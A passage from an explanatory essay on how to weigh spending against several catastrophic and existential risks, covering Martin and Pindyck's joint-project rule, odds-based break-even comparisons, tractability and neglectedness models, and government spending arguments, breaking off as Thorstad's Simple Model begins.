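Two percentages describe each type of catastrophe i. The cost of averting it is τᵢ (tau), the share of consumption that society must give up. The benefit is wᵢ, the largest share that society would give up to avert it while all the others still threaten. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility, for values of η above 1:

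- Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 is the cost in utility.
- Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 is the benefit in utility.

When η is 2, a project that takes 20 per cent of consumption has a K of 1 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or 0.25. Paying for it makes the utility loss 25 per cent larger.

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes for which this score is highest:

(1 + the sum of their Bs) ÷ (the product of their (1 + K)s).

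A society that averts nothing scores 1. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add but costs multiply".

Each project takes its share from what the others have left, so their costs multiply. A society that gives up 20 per cent of its consumption and then 10 per cent of the remainder keeps 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. As consumption shrinks, each further sacrifice reduces welfare more.

Benefits add because each type of catastrophe subtracts its own amount from X, a rate that determines society's long-run welfare. With η at 2 and the figures Martin and Pindyck use for real catastrophes, welfare is proportional to −1/X. Without catastrophes, X would be 4 per cent a year, the sum of 2 per cent for economic growth and 2 per cent for people's preference for the present over the future. The seven types Martin and Pindyck study reduce it to about 2.64 per cent. Abolishing dangerous viruses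 restores 0.5 percentage points, which is 18.9 per cent of 2.64, so B for viruses is 0.189. Abolishing another type restores that type's own amount as well, whichever types society has already abolished.

The rule sets a hurdle for a second project. Suppose society will certainly avert catastrophe 1 and is considering catastrophe 2. Averting both scores higher than averting the first alone if 1 + B₁ + B₂ is greater than (1 + B₁) × (1 + K₂), which simplifies to

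B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁.

If catastrophe 2 were the only one, averting it would be worthwhile whenever the benefit exceeded the cost, meaning B₂ ÷ K₂ was above 1. If catastrophe 1 is also averted, B₂ ÷ K₂ has to exceed a higher threshold, which rises with the benefit of averting catastrophe 1.

In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, η is 3. Averting catastrophe 1 costs 20 per cent of consumption and is worth 60 per cent. Averting catastrophe 2 costs 10 per cent and is worth 20 per cent on its own, but it isn't worth doing as well as averting catastrophe 1, because B₂ ÷ K₂ is about 2.4, below the hurdle of 6.25. Society would pay 61.7 per cent to avert both, only 1.7 points more than to avert catastrophe 1 alone. Those 1.7 points are 4.3 per cent of the consumption left after giving up 60 per cent, less than half the 10 per cent that averting catastrophe 2 costs.

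In this model, a project whose cost exceeds its benefit when judged alone is never worth doing, whatever else society does. Judging projects one at a time is therefore a safe way to reject some of them, but not a way to choose among the rest. If society is very risk-averse, it should avert only one catastrophe, however many would be worth averting on their own.

### Why averting the worst catastrophe first can be a mistake

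A government might reasonably start with the project that would do most good by itself, then ask whether to add another. Martin and Pindyck show that this can lead to the wrong set of projects. In their example η is 2, and there is one large catastrophe and two smaller, identical ones. Averting the large one costs a third of consumption and is worth a half. Averting either of the smaller ones costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. The rule gives these scores:

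| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One small | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one small | 1.39 |
| Both small ones | 1.41 |

A government that can avert only one catastrophe should choose the large one. If it then added projects one at a time, it would gain by also averting one of the small catastrophes, but lose by averting the other as well. It would stop at two projects, with a score of 1.39, and miss the best choice, which is to avert both small catastrophes and not the large one. Averting both small catastrophes costs 36 per cent of consumption, only slightly more than the third that averting the large one costs, and brings a combined benefit of 1.2 instead of 1.

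The problem arises partly because each project is all or nothing. Martin and Pindyck also consider policies that make a catastrophe rarer without eliminating it. One possibility they consider is that society can make such reductions step by step without raising the total cost. In that case, the best plan in this example eliminates both small catastrophes and makes the large one about 27 per cent rarer. A government can then rank its options by benefit relative to cost and work down the list until the benefit is too small to justify the cost. It should normally reduce the risk of at most one catastrophe partially, and either eliminate each of the others or leave it alone.

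Martin and Pindyck also drew costs and benefits at random for eight all-or-nothing catastrophes, one of which they call "doomsday" because averting it was worth so much. At a risk aversion (η) of 5, society should avert only doomsday. At 4, it should avert two others instead, and at 3, it should avert three, but still not doomsday. At lower values, averting doomsday becomes worthwhile again. Whether society should avert the largest danger can therefore depend on a seemingly technical assumption about risk aversion.

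### Seven real catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers to show how governments might use it. The table gives their guess at how often each danger would strike and how much consumption it would destroy on average. It also gives the cost of complete prevention as a permanent share of consumption, and society's willingness to pay (WTP) at two levels of risk aversion.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss | Cost | WTP, η = 2 | Avert? | WTP, η = 4 | Avert? |
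|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

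All seven projects pass the ordinary test at both levels of risk aversion, because willingness to pay for each exceeds its cost. Even so, society should avert only five of the catastrophes when η is 2 and four when η is 4. When η is 4, the amounts society would pay to avert each catastrophe on its own add up to about 91 per cent of consumption, but it would pay only 44 per cent to avert all seven together.

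Climate catastrophe is the clearest case of a danger whose priority depends on η. When η is 2, averting it is worth about as much as averting bioterrorism but costs more, and its B ÷ K of about 1.2 is below the hurdle of 1.45 set by the other five projects. When η is 4, averting it is worth more than twice as much as averting bioterrorism, because a climate catastrophe would be rare but very damaging, and a higher η gives more weight to the worst losses.

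Martin and Pindyck call these numbers "speculative and largely illustrative". For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one estimate of about 50 per cent over ten years with others of around 5 per cent. They assumed bioterrorism was equally likely. They knew of no estimate of the cost of stopping a mega-virus, so they guessed. Some results are also very close. When η is 4, storms miss the hurdle by about 2 per cent, so a slightly cheaper way of protecting coastal homes would put them on the list.

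Martin and Pindyck leave nuclear war, asteroid impacts and some other unlikely disasters out of the calculation. They convert deaths into lost consumption at a rate of about five to one, so a pandemic that kills 3.5 per cent of people counts as a 17.5 per cent fall in consumption. That rate may be reasonable for a pandemic like the Spanish flu of 1918, but it would make the death of a fifth of humanity as bad as the loss of all consumption, so extinction could not count as any worse.

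### Losses that people survive and losses that end everything

In Martin and Pindyck's example, the threat of a pandemic makes it more valuable to avert the war, but in the survival formula, the threat of an AI catastrophe makes it less valuable to avert a pandemic. Both results are correct, because they concern different kinds of loss. Martin and Pindyck's example involves a catastrophe that leaves survivors poorer and more in need of protection against the next one, while the survival formula involves a catastrophe that leaves no one alive to benefit from such protection.

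The difference is clearer if the pandemic and the war in their example each have an independent 50 per cent chance of ending humanity on the later date, and neither affects consumption if humanity survives. The utility function also needs a small change. With η at 2, utility is −1/C, which is negative at every level of consumption, so giving extinction a utility of zero would rank it above survival. Treating extinction as zero consumption doesn't work either, since −1/C falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and society would sacrifice almost everything to remove even a tiny risk.

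So let utility be 5 − 1/C while people are alive and zero after extinction. Life at a consumption of 1 is then worth 4 units per period. The 5 is invented, but adding it to the original example would not change the results, because people are alive in every case there.

If both dangers are present, humanity has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the later date, and welfare is 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5. Averting the war at no cost doubles that chance to 50 per cent and adds one unit of welfare. If the war were the only danger, averting it would raise the chance of survival from 50 to 100 per cent and add two units. The pandemic therefore halves the benefit of averting the war, as in the survival formula. In the original example, the pandemic doubles that benefit, because a war reduces utility by two units after a pandemic but by only one without it.

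Willingness to pay and the best policy also differ:

| | Each catastrophe halves consumption | Each has a 50% chance of ending humanity |
|---|---|---|
| WTP to avert one if it is the only danger | 33% | 50% |
| WTP to avert one while the other looms | 40% | 40% |
| WTP to avert both | 60% | 60% |
| Best choice if each costs 35% to avert | Avert one | Avert both |

The figures in the two middle rows match only because of the value chosen for being alive. Other values would change the percentages and could change the choice in the last row. But at any value, a second terminal danger lowers willingness to pay in this example, while a second recoverable danger raises it when η is above 1.

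In the terminal case, the good done falls by half, but willingness to pay falls by only a fifth, from 50 to 40 per cent. This is because, as with the woman without heirs, part of what society would give up is later consumption, which the pandemic may prevent people from enjoying anyway. If society paid the whole cost on the later date, it would give up as much as two thirds of its consumption then, with or without the other danger. Background risk lowers willingness to pay only if people have some other use for their money that the risk doesn't threaten.

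The rising cost of further sacrifices does apply to existential risk. If averting each terminal danger cost 38 per cent of consumption instead of 35, society should avert only one, because paying for both would leave people too poor. Even when averting one danger raises the value of averting the other, averting both can be too expensive. If each project took a large share of national income, a government would therefore need to compare whole sets of projects, as Martin and Pindyck recommend, but with the survival formula instead of their rule that benefits add.

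Many dangers could cause either a recoverable disaster or extinction. A pandemic might kill 3 per cent of people or all of them, and a programme against pandemics makes both outcomes less likely. Other recoverable disasters raise the value of preventing the milder outcome, while a background risk of extinction lowers the value of preventing either.

Martin and Pindyck's figures give a rough idea of how much extinction risk lowers the value of averting recoverable disasters. In their model, a constant annual chance of extinction that nobody can reduce has the same effect as greater impatience, because it makes later years less likely to happen. Suppose Ord's total of 1 in 6 over the century were spread evenly, at about 0.18 per cent a year. With η at 2, willingness to pay to avert mega-viruses would fall from 15.9 to about 15.0 per cent of consumption. If the chance of extinction were 1 per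 cent a year, or about 63 per cent over a century, willingness to pay would fall to about 12 per cent. Averting a climate catastrophe would then be worth 3.5 per cent, which is less than its cost, so it would fail even the ordinary cost-benefit test.

### When the donor is small

A grant of $10 million is about a ten-millionth of the world economy, too little to make society noticeably poorer. The donor can therefore ignore how the grant affects the value of everyone's remaining consumption. Martin and Pindyck agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for projects that are small compared with the economy, provided there are not too many of them.

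The proviso matters more to governments than to her. Martin and Pindyck imagine a society that faces a large number of identical small catastrophes. Averting each one is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent. Every project is therefore worth doing on its own, but society should carry out only 17 of them if η is 2, and only 6 if η is 4, because together the small projects affect consumption as much as a few large ones. This would matter for existential risk only if total spending on prevention became a substantial share of the world's income.

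The survival formula applies the same discount for background risk to the donor's pandemic grant as to a programme a thousand times the size.

Our donor is also unlikely to repeat the mistake of the government that averts the worst catastrophe first, committing a third of its consumption to one project, and then can't afford the better pair. She gives a small amount at a time and can reconsider before each grant. Her problem is also simpler than Martin and Pindyck's, since she has already set her budget and only needs to decide how to divide it.

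Her success could still change what others choose to pay for, as in the research on vaccines. Suppose private donors avert the war in the terminal example, and averting the pandemic costs society 45 per cent of its consumption. With both dangers present, society would have paid only 40 per cent to avert either one, so it would have done nothing. With the war averted, it will pay up to 50 per cent, so it averts the pandemic as well. Donors have the opposite effect in the recoverable example if the cost is 35 per cent. Society would have averted one catastrophe by itself, but once donors have averted the war, it will pay only 33 per cent to avert the pandemic, so it lets the pandemic happen. The donors save society money but don't reduce the number of catastrophes. Real governments may not respond this neatly, and the evidence from immunisation concerns much smaller decisions about individual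 health.

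## How should a large, stubborn risk be weighed against a small, tractable one?

A donor with a fixed budget may have to choose between a danger that is likely but hard to reduce and one that is unlikely but easy to reduce. The good a grant does depends on both the size of the risk and the share of it that the grant removes. "Work on the biggest risk" and "work on the most tractable risk" are both common advice, but they conflict in this case, and neither can be right in general because each considers only one of these factors.

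To account for both a risk's size and its tractability, 80,000 Hours multiplies scale, solvability and neglectedness. The product is the good done per extra dollar. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this is true by definition, however results depend on spending. The formula helps a donor organise her estimates, but she has to get them from elsewhere.

### Counting neglect twice

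Multiplying scale, neglectedness and tractability works only if the three factors don't overlap, and as people ordinarily use the terms, they do. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability*, a reference entry, credits this criticism to Robert Wiblin, who argued in 2016 that the vague boundaries between the three questions lead to double counting. A problem may remain serious because nobody has worked on it, and progress may be easy for the same reason. Someone who scores it highly for scale and tractability on those grounds, and also for neglectedness, counts the same fact three times.

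Suppose two risks are equally large, and doubling the money spent on either would remove a tenth of it. Funders spend $10 million a year on the first and $1 billion on the second. An extra dollar does 100 times as much good on the first, only because its budget is smaller. An assessor who judges tractability by what an extra dollar would achieve has already included that factor of 100. If she then multiplies by another 100 for neglectedness, she counts the difference in budgets twice, and the first risk looks 10,000 times as pressing as the second.

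80,000 Hours gives each factor a score, in which every two points stand for a factor of ten, and adds the scores. The assessor's mistake would change a problem's total by four points. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap between two problems' totals is four points or more, so this one mistake could make two equally pressing problems look clearly different.

A donor weighing the two risks should ask what share of each problem would be solved by doubling its budget. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the organisation replaced a qualitative score for solvability with this definition. Doubling the budget might reduce the damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, but by only 1 per cent where it is slow. A donor who has estimated tractability directly should not give a field extra credit for being small, because the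 estimate already includes neglectedness.

### The break-even rule

For existential risks, the survival formula shows how much weight to give to size. Suppose a grant cuts a risk of p₁ by a fraction c of itself. The chance of surviving both dangers rises by c × p₁ × (1 − p₂). The same proportional cut in the other risk raises it by c × p₂ × (1 − p₁). Dividing the first gain by the second removes c:

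ratio of the gains = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)].

A risk's **odds** are p ÷ (1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. So if two risks are independent, the value of cutting either one by a given proportion is proportional to its odds.

If the AI risk is 50 per cent, its odds are 1, and if the pandemic risk is 10 per cent, its odds are 1/9, so the ratio is 9. Cutting each risk by a hundredth of itself produces gains in the same ratio. Lowering the AI risk from 50 to 49.5 per cent raises the chance of survival by 0.45 percentage points, and lowering the pandemic risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent raises it by 0.05.

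Pandemic work must therefore achieve nine times the proportional reduction in risk per dollar to match AI work. If $10 million would remove a thousandth of the AI risk, the same sum would have to remove nine thousandths of the pandemic risk. Either grant would then raise the chance of survival by 0.045 percentage points.

Comparing probabilities alone would set the hurdle too low, at 5, although the error is negligible when both risks are small.

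The rule also assumes that the two risks are independent. If the two catastrophes excluded each other, the required advantage in tractability would be a factor of 5, the ratio of their probabilities. If the pandemic could strike only in worlds that AI would destroy anyway, no advantage in tractability would be enough.

### Dividing 100 units between two risks

A donor can use the break-even rule to decide where the next dollar should go. A funder with a larger budget changes the risks as they spend it, so the best place for the next dollar can change before the budget runs out.

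Suppose a funder has 100 units of money to divide between two independent risks. Risk A, the large and stubborn one, starts at 30 per cent and halves with every 200 units spent on it. Risk B starts at 5 per cent and halves with every 20 units. Each unit therefore removes about ten times as large a share of B as of A.

At the start, the odds of A are about 0.43 and those of B about 0.053, a ratio of 8.1. B is ten times as tractable, which is more than that ratio, so the first unit should go to B even though A is six times as likely. After about six units, B has fallen to 4.1 per cent and the ratio of the odds has reached 10, which makes the two risks equally good targets. From then on the funder should keep the ratio at 10 by spending seven or eight units on A for every unit on B. When the money runs out, A has received about 83 units and B about 17.

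| Units for A | Units for B | Risk A afterwards | Risk B afterwards | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 66.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 30.0% | 0.2% | 69.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 25.2% | 0.9% | 74.1% |
| 100 | 0 | 21.2% | 5.0% | 74.8% |
| 94 | 6 | 21.7% | 4.1% | 75.2% |
| 83 | 17 | 22.5% | 2.8% | 75.3% |

Working on the tractable risk, B, is a good rule for only the first six units. Eliminating B entirely would raise the chance of survival by just 3.5 points, and most of that gain comes early. A funder who keeps following the rule ends up paying to shrink a risk that has almost gone, while risk A is still at 30 per cent.

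For a budget of this size, "work on the big one" is much the safer of the two rules, because it does only half a point worse than the best split. It also does better than dividing the money evenly. But a funder with only five units should ignore it, since five units add 0.56 points if spent on B and 0.49 if spent on A.

Which risk should get the first few units depends on details that nobody could know. If risk B halved with every 25 units instead of every 20, the first four units should go to A, but the final split would still be 87 to 13. A large funder can therefore start with the wrong risk and do little harm, provided it reassesses the split as it spends the money.

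### Problems of unknown difficulty

In that example each unit removes the same share of the remaining risk, so the gains shrink only because there is less risk left. In real fields, returns usually also diminish because people take the best opportunities first. Research poses a further difficulty because nobody knows how much work a solution will take.

Cotton-Barratt, in a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, builds a model from this ignorance. He assumes that a problem has some difficulty D, and that people solve it completely once they have spent D and not before. They don't know D even to within a factor of ten. He suggests spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

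ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a safeguard might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion to invent. That range spans about ten doublings, so if each is equally likely to contain the true cost, each has about a 10 per cent chance. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million is then as likely to produce the safeguard as raising it from $500 million to $1 billion, but costs a five-hundredth as much.

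Failure also narrows the range of what the answer could cost. If researchers have spent $10 million without success, finding the answer must take between $10 million and $1 billion in total, and the next million has about a 2 per cent chance of finding it. After $100 million without success, that chance is about 0.4 per cent. Spending has risen tenfold, but the value of the next million has fallen only fivefold because the remaining range is narrower.

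The model fits badly when people know more than this. They may know that any solution must include a routine stage that costs $100 million, so spending only the first few million cannot solve the problem. Or they may have a slow method that is sure to work at a known price, so much of the probability of success is concentrated at that price.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt uses the model to value extra research. An extra dollar is worth k × B ÷ z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier and z is the total spent so far. The terms match the three-factor framework, though he had not set out to reproduce it. B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to solvability.

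He then breaks k into parts. One is the probability of ever succeeding within the range considered, and another allows for the possibility that success is not yet within reach. Either can make the work worthless, as with a perpetual motion machine or a journey to another star. The remaining part is 1 ÷ ln(y ÷ z), which depends on how much more work the problem might need. A hundredfold error in the upper limit changes the answer by only a factor of two, because the logarithm is 4.6 if the limit is 100 times current spending and 9.2 if it is 10,000 times.

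As an illustration, he assumes that nuclear fusion receives $5 billion a year, would be worth $1,000 billion a year if it worked, and has an even chance of succeeding by the time total spending reaches 100 times the amount spent so far. On these assumptions, an extra dollar yields roughly $22 of benefit.

That calculation values a solution for arriving sooner, but for an existential risk it matters only whether the solution arrives before the catastrophe. If a dollar spent now achieves the same as one spent later, the donor should divide by the total that people will have spent by then, not by the total so far. This makes a field less neglected if it will soon attract much more money. For example, if people have spent $100 million on a safeguard so far and will have spent $1 billion by the time the danger arrives, an extra dollar today is worth a tenth of what the donor would get by dividing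 by the current total.

### Whole fields

Progress across a whole field may be more regular than progress on any one problem in it. In *Part 4* of the series (2015), Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of the resources in a field yields about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt derives the law by assuming that the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and have little to do with their benefits. If researchers start with the easiest problems, raising total spending from $1 million to $10 million lets them solve about as many more as raising it from $10 million to $100 million.

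His evidence is suggestive. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources used to develop them have grown exponentially, as would happen with logarithmic returns. But he acknowledges that drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons. He also expects returns to be above the logarithmic pattern early in a field's life and below it late.

Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields, which could matter for existential risk because much of the work is new. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. If progress follows the square root of spending, a tenfold increase in spending reduces the value of the next dollar to about a third of what it was, compared with a tenth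 if returns are logarithmic. A donor who assumes logarithmic returns in a young field may therefore move money elsewhere too soon.

Combined with the odds, returns that depend on doublings give a simple rule for existential risks:

value of the next dollar is proportional to odds × solvability ÷ current spending.

If two risks have probabilities of 50 and 10 per cent and are equally solvable, funders together should spend nine times as much on the larger one. If they already spend twenty times as much on it, the next dollar should go to the smaller one.

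Some problems don't have diminishing returns. If the solution is to pay people to do a known job, such as stockpiling masks, the millionth mask may cost no more than the first, so the small size of the existing programme is no reason to favour that problem. *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes a version by Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of existing work on the cost-effectiveness of further work. That effect may be positive, negative or zero.

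### How widely can tractability vary?

In 2022 Thomas Kwa argued that most problems people seriously consider fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. He was discussing the effect of doubling resources, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability. If one risk could easily be a million times as tractable as another, their sizes would hardly matter in choosing between them.

Kwa argues that most solvable problems are within a factor of ten of an ordinary problem in tractability. He assumes that doubling the resources for an ordinary problem would solve a tenth of it in expectation. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress. He thinks humanity could do better than that on most problems that have a solution, including some very hard ones such as starting a colony on Mars. A single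 doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the ordinary one, and such problems are rare.

Kwa allows exceptions for problems that may be impossible or that nobody knows how to approach. Some people would put AI alignment in the second group. A commenter on Kwa's essay cited Rob Bensinger, who had described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation, as seeing no promising way to approach the core of the problem. Another commenter thought that attempts to influence the long-run course of human culture might differ in tractability by a factor of a million or more.

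One critic used illustrative numbers to dispute the view that nearly everyone concerned with the long-run future should work on AI. If an AI catastrophe were 100 times as likely as a biological one but 10,000 times less tractable, the critic argued, AI would be the wrong priority. A defender of AI work replied that tractability would have to differ by a factor of at least 100 or 1,000 to offset the difference in risk, and that this was unlikely.

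The critic's conclusion follows from the critic's numbers. With risks of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the ratio of the odds is 111, so a 10,000-fold advantage in tractability would make biological work about 90 times better per dollar. Kwa's argument does not rule this out, because it is about the effect of doubling a field's funding, not of adding a dollar. If AI were 100 times less solvable and already had 100 times the funding, a dollar would remove a 10,000 times smaller share of the risk. If the two fields had equal funding, however, Kwa's range would leave AI work slightly ahead. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much people already spend on each risk, which is easier to find out than how hard alignment is.

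In *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on rough calculations with the three factors, Lizka (2025) accepts the core of Kwa's argument but thinks people apply it carelessly. One problem is that a given kind of work may solve only part of a problem, whatever the budget. Lizka doubts, for example, that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero.

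A limit of this kind can reverse the result of the 100-unit example. Suppose no available work can bring risk A below 20 per cent, and every 200 units spent on it halve only the 10 points above that. The first 37 units should now go to B, and the best final split is about 57 to A and 43 to B, which gives a 71.0 per cent chance of survival. Putting everything into B gives 69.9 per cent and putting everything into A gives 69.3, so "work on the tractable one" is now the better rule. Risk A is as large as before, but two thirds of it can't be removed, so a donor should count only the part of a risk that the work she can fund might remove.

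Lizka also describes how assuming that solvability varies by at most a factor of 100 can make almost any cause look good. Someone could redefine a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach. The problem would then be about 1,000 times as important, while its solvability could fall by at most a factor of 100. The project would appear ten times better, even though the money would go to the same 100 people.

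This can happen unintentionally. "Making advanced AI go well" covers far more than any alignment grant could affect, and "preventing engineered pandemics" far more than a better air filter could. The opposite mistake is to measure the importance of a broad problem but count only the spending of the few organisations that use its name. Lizka advises drawing the same boundary for all three factors, and trusts such estimates most when they compare narrow, similar problems such as malaria and diabetes.

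### If governments already spend to save lives

Differences in tractability might also disappear because someone has already taken advantage of them. If one risk is unusually cheap to reduce, a government that wants to save lives will spend on it until the cheap opportunities run out. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden examine what this would leave for a donor who also counts future lives. Their chapter, published in 2025, is called *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*

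In one model, policymakers maximise U, the expected number of current lives, and a donor maximises W, the expected number of current and future lives. Both are scaled to equal 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if humanity soon goes extinct. A plague that kills a quarter of people reduces U to 0.75, but its effect on W depends on whether the population recovers.

Policymakers have a fixed budget to divide among possible disasters, and spending on each one lowers its probability with diminishing returns. Let rᵢ be the amount by which the last dollar spent on disaster i lowers its probability. If policymakers spend something on every disaster, their best division makes

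rᵢ × (1 − Uᵢ)

the same for all of them, where Uᵢ is the value of U if disaster i happens. Otherwise they could save more lives by moving a dollar from one disaster to another. A donor with a small budget gains rᵢ × (1 − Wᵢ) from one more dollar. Since policymakers have already made the first quantity equal everywhere, her gain is proportional to

(1 − Wᵢ) ÷ (1 − Uᵢ).

Alexandrie and Eden's long-term value ratio is the proportion of all current and future lives lost in a disaster, divided by the proportion of current lives lost. It does not include the disaster's probability or tractability.

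Suppose the plague would kill a quarter of people. Policymakers will spend on preventing it until the last dollar reduces its probability by four times as much as a dollar spent on preventing extinction reduces the probability of extinction. If the population would later recover, so that the plague would reduce the number of lives in the long run by only 1 per cent, the donor's next dollar does 4 × 0.01, or one twenty-fifth, as much good against the plague as against extinction. If the population would stay a quarter smaller for ever, the figure is 4 × 0.25, so the dollar does equal good against either risk.

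Extinction always has a ratio of 1, so under the model, a donor choosing between two extinction risks has no reason to prefer either, however much they differ in size or tractability. If she believes that AI work does more good than pandemic work, or the reverse, she must also believe that governments have not balanced their spending in this way.

Alexandrie and Eden mainly ask whether anything can match extinction risk. The usual argument that nothing can, which goes back to Parfit, holds only if the population recovers from every smaller disaster and saving lives is the most cost-effective way to raise the long-run population. They accept for the sake of argument that every good life counts equally whenever it is lived and that most lives lie in the far future. They then test the recovery assumption in three standard models of how many children people have, for a disaster that kills people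 but spares buildings and machines.

| What determines family size | What follows the disaster | Long-term value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | People have as many children as before, so the population stays smaller by the same proportion | 1 |
| Natural resources (the Malthusian model) | Survivors have more resources each and more children, until the population is back at its ceiling | Below 1 |
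| Parents' choice between children and consumption (the Barro–Becker model) | Wages rise, which makes children more affordable but makes the time they take more costly | Below 1 if the disaster kills under about 13%, above 1 if it kills more |

In the Barro–Becker model, the ratio peaks at just under 2.4 for a disaster that kills about 35 per cent of people. Alexandrie and Eden treat this only as a sign that the ratio can exceed 1. The Malthusian model is the only one of the three in which the population reliably recovers. But in that model people could also raise the long-run population by permanently expanding the supply of resources, so saving lives isn't the only good option.

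Their most general result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half its capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages and family sizes don't change, so the population stays half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is exactly 1.

Alexandrie and Eden also construct a project with the same property. For each life a bed net programme saves, at $5,000, the project adds $40,000 of capital, roughly the amount per person in the world economy. Spending $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life, which permanently raises the population by a tiny proportion. If the future would otherwise hold 10²⁴ lives, that adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ more, over a thousand times a published estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally, since it requires today's economic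 model of fertility to hold for as long as humanity lasts. The example shows that reducing extinction risk isn't uniquely valuable in this model, but it isn't a good reason to fund bed nets and capital.

There are more practical reasons to doubt the assumption about governments. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if only people alive now count. They estimate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

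Alexandrie and Eden's model is consistent with governments spending too little overall, because its policymakers have a fixed budget that may be far too small. But the model fails if governments neglect some disasters more than others, which seems likely because voters have experienced floods and epidemics but not extinction. In that case, the neglected risks still offer cheap ways to save current lives, and tractability matters again.

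The comparison is also difficult because governments rarely buy protection against disasters of only one size. A vaccine stockpile makes both a mild epidemic and an extinction-level pandemic less likely, so the two don't have separate budgets. The donor's grant would have a mixture of long-term value ratios, which makes different kinds of work closer in value but doesn't establish which is best.

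Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight. The main difference would be in projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Alexandrie and Eden's formula doesn't cover these projects if governments spend nothing on them, because it assumes policymakers have already funded every option up to the same point. A donor who counts future lives and believes that governments are sensible but short-sighted should consider these projects first.

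### When to split the money

A large funder should split its money when its own spending would use up the better option's advantage, which happens after six units in the 100-unit example. A small donor almost never reaches that point. Suppose others have already put 95 units into A and 5 into B. B is then the better target for the next 13 units, so a donor with one unit should give all of it to B. If others have put 60 into A and 40 into B, A is better for about the next 220 units, and she should give everything to A. In both cases, splitting her own grant 83 to 17 would be a mistake, because that ideal ratio applies to everyone's money combined.

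Being unsure which risk is the better target doesn't change this. If she thinks a grant to A is equally likely to add 2 units of good or 10, its expected value is 6, and she should prefer it to a grant that would certainly add 5. Dividing the money would make her result more predictable but worse on average. She does have reason to fund a small trial of something new if she or others would learn from it how tractable a problem is. She may also have to concentrate her money more than the formula implies, since half the cost of a laboratory may buy nothing useful.

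People choosing careers have another reason to work on different risks, which is that their strengths differ. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Someone with such an advantage in biology could make up for the ninefold disadvantage of working on a 10 per cent risk instead of a 50 per cent one, while most of their colleagues could not. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends that large groups take a "portfolio approach", working out the best overall division of people and then considering who is relatively best at what.

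Coordination matters even among identical donors. Suppose a hundred people have one unit each and, before anyone has given, all learn from the same analysis that the next unit should go to risk B. If they all act on it at once, B receives all 100 units and the chance of survival is 69.9 per cent. If they give one after another, each checking what earlier donors have done, about 17 choose B and 83 choose A. The chance of survival is then 75.3 per cent, even though each donor funds only one risk.

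## Do the dangers of later centuries cut the value of surviving this one?

The survival formula treats each catastrophe as happening at most once. But if humanity escapes an engineered pandemic this century, people will still know how to engineer one in the next. If such dangers return every century, surviving this one only brings humanity to the next, where it faces them again.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the dangers of later centuries greatly lower the value of preventing existential catastrophes. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. *High risk, low reward*, his paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, develops the argument, starting from what he calls the Simple Model.

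### The Simple Model

The model has three assumptions. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Every century brings the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. Every such catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so this one contributes (1 − r) × v to the expected total, the next (1 − r)² × v, and so on. The sum is

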